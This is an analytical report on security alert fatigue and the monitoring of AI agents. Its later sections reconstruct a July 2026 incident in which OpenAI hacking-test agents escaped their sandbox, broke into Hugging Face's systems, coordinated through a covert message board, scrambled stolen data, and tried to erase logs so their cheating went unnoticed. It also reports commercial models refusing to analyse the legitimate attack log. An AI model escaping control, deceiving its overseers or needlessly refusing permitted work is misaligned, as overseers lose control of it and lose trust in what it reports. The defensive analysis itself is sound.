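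A high approval rate alone can't prove that. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, almost the same as a developer who approves everything without reading it. Under the same assumption, users who refuse 3% of prompts are refusing many more than safety requires, perhaps because the agent misunderstood what they wanted.

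Planted commands avoid this problem because experimenters know the right answer in advance. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. These results are much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

Anthropic's test is weaker evidence of fatigue. The refusal rate fell during a session, as it would if testers were tiring, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start, when they had seen few prompts. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts at work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened in a test environment. The testers who got through the most prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain the fall in refusals. Placing the dangerous command at random would rule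 out that explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were as broad as the Python rules that OpenAI found among Codex users. About 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. People clearly find permission prompts a burden, and many remove them instead of reading them less carefully.

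Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Accurate alerts about risky behaviour

People who want more alerts can object that many "false" alerts are accurate. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed distinguished false alarms from benign triggers, which are accurate alerts about something the organisation has decided to accept. One of the analysts' customers sells drop tables, a type of furniture, and every sale caused a false alarm from a rule that looks for "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. Another rule accurately reported computers running an outdated and vulnerable version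 of Java, but many companies keep old versions because their other software needs them. Most of the alerts behind the 99% estimate were benign triggers like this one.

A company that silences accurate alerts could miss exposures like those in Intezer's 5.8%. The main exposure in that group was agents started with an option that turns off permission prompts. In every sample that Fishbein examined, a developer was doing legitimate work. But in a publicly documented case, attackers exploited this option to run malicious code without anyone's approval. Agents running this way were also the largest source of false positives. A company that exempted them from its rules would get rid of many useless alerts but lose track of which agents run without permission prompts. Sophos made a similar argument for continuing to block agents that decrypt saved passwords.

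People can be slow to respond even to accurate alerts if those alerts rarely require action. Almost all of the 11,745 alarms in the Philadelphia study were valid, but nurses took about ten minutes to answer most of them because a valid alarm usually required nothing from them.

The better solution is to keep the finding but move it to a list of known risks, with an owner and a review date. An agent with its prompts turned off is a lasting condition, so a single entry there is more useful than paging someone every time the agent runs a command. Fishbein similarly recommends correcting the noisiest rules and searching regularly for disabled prompts, unauthorised tunnels and risky access grants instead of waiting for an alert. If such an agent suddenly appeared on a server that handles payments, that would still justify paging someone.

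### Measuring a team's own alerts

An operator can't learn from Intezer's customers or Philadelphia's nurses whether its own alerts work. Four measures would cover most of what it needs.

Teams should calculate precision separately for each rule, because a combined figure doesn't show which rules produce the false alerts. Suppose one rule sends 900 alerts a month, none of them real, and another sends 20, of which ten are real. Their combined precision is 1.1%, which might persuade a manager that the system is useless, although one rule is right half the time. Analysts should also be able to label an alert as harm, exposure or false alarm, so that nobody deletes a rule just because it finds exposures and never an intruder.

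Time to acknowledgement is the time between an alert and the first person's response. Prophet Security's *AI SOC Statistics* reports an average of 56 minutes, based on a survey of nearly 300 security leaders. In the build repair, the agent opened its outside connection about three minutes after the alert. Teams should look at the slowest responses as well as the average, and compare busy and quiet periods. If people respond slowly only when the queue is long, they lack time. If they respond slowly even when it is short, they have probably stopped expecting the alerts to matter. People can also click "acknowledge" without reading the alert, so the time until someone opens the trace is a better measure.

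When a team measures the share of alerts that nobody opens, it should exclude those that software closed and check them separately. An analyst can review a random sample of the closed alerts each month. If a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of closures are wrong. Even a 1% error rate would mean about 600 wrong closures among the roughly 60,000 alerts that Intezer's software closed.

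None of these figures includes harm that produced no alert. To estimate how much is missed, the operator has to plant tests, for example by having an agent read a fake password file and send the contents to a server the company controls. The people on duty shouldn't know when a test is coming, and some tests should come late in a shift or after a run of false alarms, when attention is likely to be lowest. A few tests give only a rough estimate. If a team catches 18 of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

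When a test event is missed, the operator should find out which step failed. The log may have lacked the event, no rule may have matched it, a cooldown may have held back the alert, or software or a person may have closed the alert. Alert fatigue could be the cause only if a person closed it. Asking the analyst to explain the decision, as Moosmann and colleagues did, would help to tell a tired reader from one who lacked the information to judge.

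## What the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows about logs and alerts

We can also look for the step that failed in one real intrusion, because both companies involved have published detailed accounts. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running those models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

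### Five days of activity

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The accompanying replay counts 17,613 recovered actions, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The daily figures below come from a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
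|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up communications |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying out data and cleaning up, until Hugging Face cut access |

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on the Saturday. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside its own infrastructure. Its production logs could therefore show little of what happened on the first two days.

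On the Saturday, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. Most actions in the campaign achieved nothing. In a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of the 6,280 clusters would need about 1,050 hours, or half a working year.

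### Whose logs made the reconstruction possible

Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion action by action, which supporters of full recording can cite, but much of the record came from the attackers' side. The agents had taken over someone else's code-testing sandbox and used it as their base. According to the part of the timeline reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while fighting off the intrusion, then matched them with its own logs from the affected systems.

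Most victims can't count on getting an intruder's logs. A company that investigates its own agents is better placed because it controls the harness. OpenAI had the transcripts of its test runs and traced the agents' behaviour back to 20 April, when one of them first wrote a file to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that the agents later used as a message board.

Hugging Face's reconstruction is also incomplete. The company's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), mentioned "tens of thousands" of automated actions and a full log of more than 17,000 events. The later timeline describes the 17,600 actions as those the company could recover, so the true total may be higher.

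The two companies' records also give different times for some events. Hugging Face dates the first command with full control of the outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's technical report dates the first code the agents ran there to 08:30 and their first confirmed full control to 11:34. An investigator with only one set of logs would not have known that the time was in doubt.

The agents split their data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that the key had leaked in various places across the logs. Investigators used it to decode most of the hidden material and found about four times as many secrets as the plain search had.

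This is a good reason to keep content as well as decisions. If the logs had cut off long entries to save space, some of the encoded pieces might have been impossible to put back together. Redaction software that recognises passwords by their usual form would probably have missed the scrambled ones, leaving live credentials in a log the operator thought was clean.

A random 1% sample of the actions would have contained about 176, more than enough to detect the intrusion. But to respond to it, Hugging Face had to find and replace every stolen credential, and the sample would have missed most of the actions that revealed them.

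Hugging Face also used its logs to establish what the agents had not done. noze reports that the company used network records to rule out bulk copying of one internal database. The only customer content that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed was five datasets connected with the hacking tests. Showing that something did not happen requires more complete records than showing that it did, because a missing entry could be the one that matters. noze also reports that a review found no unauthorised changes or branches in the company's code, but OpenAI's later report describes an agent that modified a private code repository and proposed a change on a branch that was later deleted. Both reports could be true if the review covered only the code and branches that still existed.

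Hugging Face had a detailed log but still needed to take precautions. SANS's *SEC536*, a security course description, reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff couldn't tell scattered test code from real tools for hiding an intruder. The company also replaced credentials for groups of machines that the agents had never directly accessed.

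### Reading the log after commercial models refused

Hugging Face used models to read the log, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. With the first models it tried, the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests. ZenML and noze identify those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Purdue's reviewing model had the same problem on a smaller scale.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Agents built on the model reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. They also decoded the hidden data and helped build a tool for browsing the 17,600 actions. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also meant that the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the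 company.

Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and test such a model before they need it. The company has an interest in this advice because its business is distributing open models, but the refusals are a good reason to follow it. An operator that relies solely on a commercial model to read large logs could lose that option during an attack. The operator also needs enough computing power to run the replacement, which a small company may not have.

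### Hugging Face's alert did not page anyone

Hugging Face's software detected the intrusion. The company uses a model to triage its security data, and said in its 16 July statement that "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise." This means the software linked several signs that might have meant little individually.

The two summaries of the later timeline agree that the alert's severity was too low, but differ on whether the software linked the signals in time. According to ZenML, the software linked them correctly but rated their severity too low and did not page the person on duty, so the company lost time. noze reports that the software did not link the signals while the attack was under way. Hugging Face's statement supports ZenML's version, although both could be right if the software linked the signals late. The company's list of repairs also suggests a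 failure to reach people, since it includes a change to ensure that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The length of the delay is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, so that would put detection around Saturday, the day the agents got in. If "detecting" means the software's first linked alert, the software was quick and nearly all the delay came afterwards. If it means the moment a person understood the alert, Hugging Face spent the two days stopping the attack, and better paging would have saved less time.

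Either way, a prompt page could have made a difference. These are the main events of the Saturday, from OpenAI's report and noze's summary:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first reveals internal data to an agent |
| 05:04 | Agents post the stolen credentials on their message board |
| 16:07 | An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server |
| 22:43 | A stolen credential gives an agent administrator access to several groups of machines |

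Nobody could realistically have stopped the first theft, because the credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. But more than six and a half hours passed between the first command and the wider administrator access. A person who was paged at 16:07 and took 56 minutes, the average Prophet Security reports, would still have had over five hours to act. In the build repair, by contrast, only software could have reacted in time. An intrusion with many steps gives people more chances to interrupt it, provided someone tells them about an early step.

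The case supports linking signals, but it doesn't prove that only a model could have linked them. A fixed rule might also have fired when a server that processes datasets began using administrator credentials. The published accounts don't compare models with fixed rules on the same data.

### OpenAI's alerts reached people

At OpenAI, the alerts got through. The company's monitoring produced three important ones, all on weekends, and staff investigated each time.

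| Date | What set off the alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | An agent probing the network for open services | A hacking test was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | Let the test continue |
| Sunday 5 July | Trouble with Artifactory, which had stopped working the night before | Someone had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
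| Sunday 19 July | Unusual requests by accounts linked to Artifactory | Agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

The responders on 27 June correctly traced the activity to a test, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. A known source can make an alert look harmless, particularly when the source is an agent that someone has asked to hack. The initial signal was also of a kind that Google Cloud rates as low severity by default.

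OpenAI had an even earlier warning around 26 May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. By early July, two groups of employees had seen the message board, but OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it or understand why the communication mattered. Better logs wouldn't fix this failure, because the company already had the information but hadn't got it to the people who could have acted on it.

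The repair after the second alert also failed, in less than 47 hours. The rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, the hacking tests resumed the next day, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. They had set up a new message board by that afternoon. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators whom OpenAI invited to study the agents' behaviour, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July.

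OpenAI had detailed records of this activity, including the reasoning the models wrote down before they acted. But it had focused its software for monitoring such reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests. The company had much of the evidence it needed, but no program was reading it at the time. An operator who records everything and reviews only part of it could make the same mistake.

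Some agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the test's scoring software wouldn't notice they were cheating. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to change the record of their tool calls affected the logs used for scoring and monitoring. This supports keeping an agent's log where the agent can't edit it.

### Why the two companies took until 20 July to connect the events

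Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

The alert on 19 July didn't immediately show that the two events were connected either. It concerned agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which wasn't part of the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents hadn't done anything to trigger an alert, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out.

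The two companies connected their investigations by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this was when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account in its own evidence.

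The credentials, the server name and the account appeared in both sets of records and were enough to connect them, so neither company needed the other's full logs. A company that discovers an intrusion could share such details with others early, without revealing prompts or customer data. It isn't clear when Hugging Face first found the server name, or whether sharing it on 16 July would have saved the four days.

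Most of this account of OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The company hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its main findings. It also gave three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, six days on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is mainly about what the agents did and why. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end before the alert of 19 July, so the investigation can't independently confirm why the connection wasn't made until the next day.

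### How the companies changed their alerts

Hugging Face's promise to page someone within minutes would not have been enough to prevent a repeat, because faster paging for high-severity alerts doesn't help if software rates a serious alert too low. According to ZenML, certain patterns of behaviour now also trigger a critical alert, which addresses this problem more directly.

OpenAI changed its monitoring and its rules for responding to alerts. It is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to research tests, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone who can stop the experiment, at any hour. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

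Under that last rule, responders now need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building software to end a test if nobody answers the page.

An hour is still a long time for agents this fast, since they would take about 320 recorded actions in that time at their average rate on 11 July. The rule works best if the first alert comes well before the serious harm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

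The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its search for this behaviour after it knew what to look for, and its report gives no false-positive rate for the monitoring. A monitor that would have caught these agents might also page staff about hundreds of harmless tests. Paging staff would not have guaranteed the right response either, since they investigated the June alert and let the test continue.

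OpenAI also ran Codex's Auto-review on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Those tests were preliminary, and they too leave unclear how many harmless actions it would have flagged.

### Whether alert fatigue played a part

If ZenML's account is correct, the software never paged anyone about the alert, so fatigue can't directly explain the delay at Hugging Face, though it could have contributed indirectly. Companies often reserve pages for the highest severities because too many false ones have worn people out, and Hugging Face says its triage model exists to separate real signals from "the daily noise". But Hugging Face hasn't said how it chose its paging threshold, and the software may have misclassified the alert.

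People at OpenAI investigated all three alerts, but they might still have been too used to strange behaviour from hacking tests to recognise a dangerous case. They might equally have been fully alert and underestimated what the agents could do, as few people had seen agents cooperate in this way before. Fewer false alerts would help with the first problem, and better guidance on when to stop a test would help with the second.

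Telling them apart would require the companies to publish how many alerts the same staff received in the preceding weeks, how many were false and how long people spent on each alert. Even then, one intrusion couldn't establish how often either company's alerts are right. Somebody also caught this intrusion, and one that produced no alert would have left no timeline to study.
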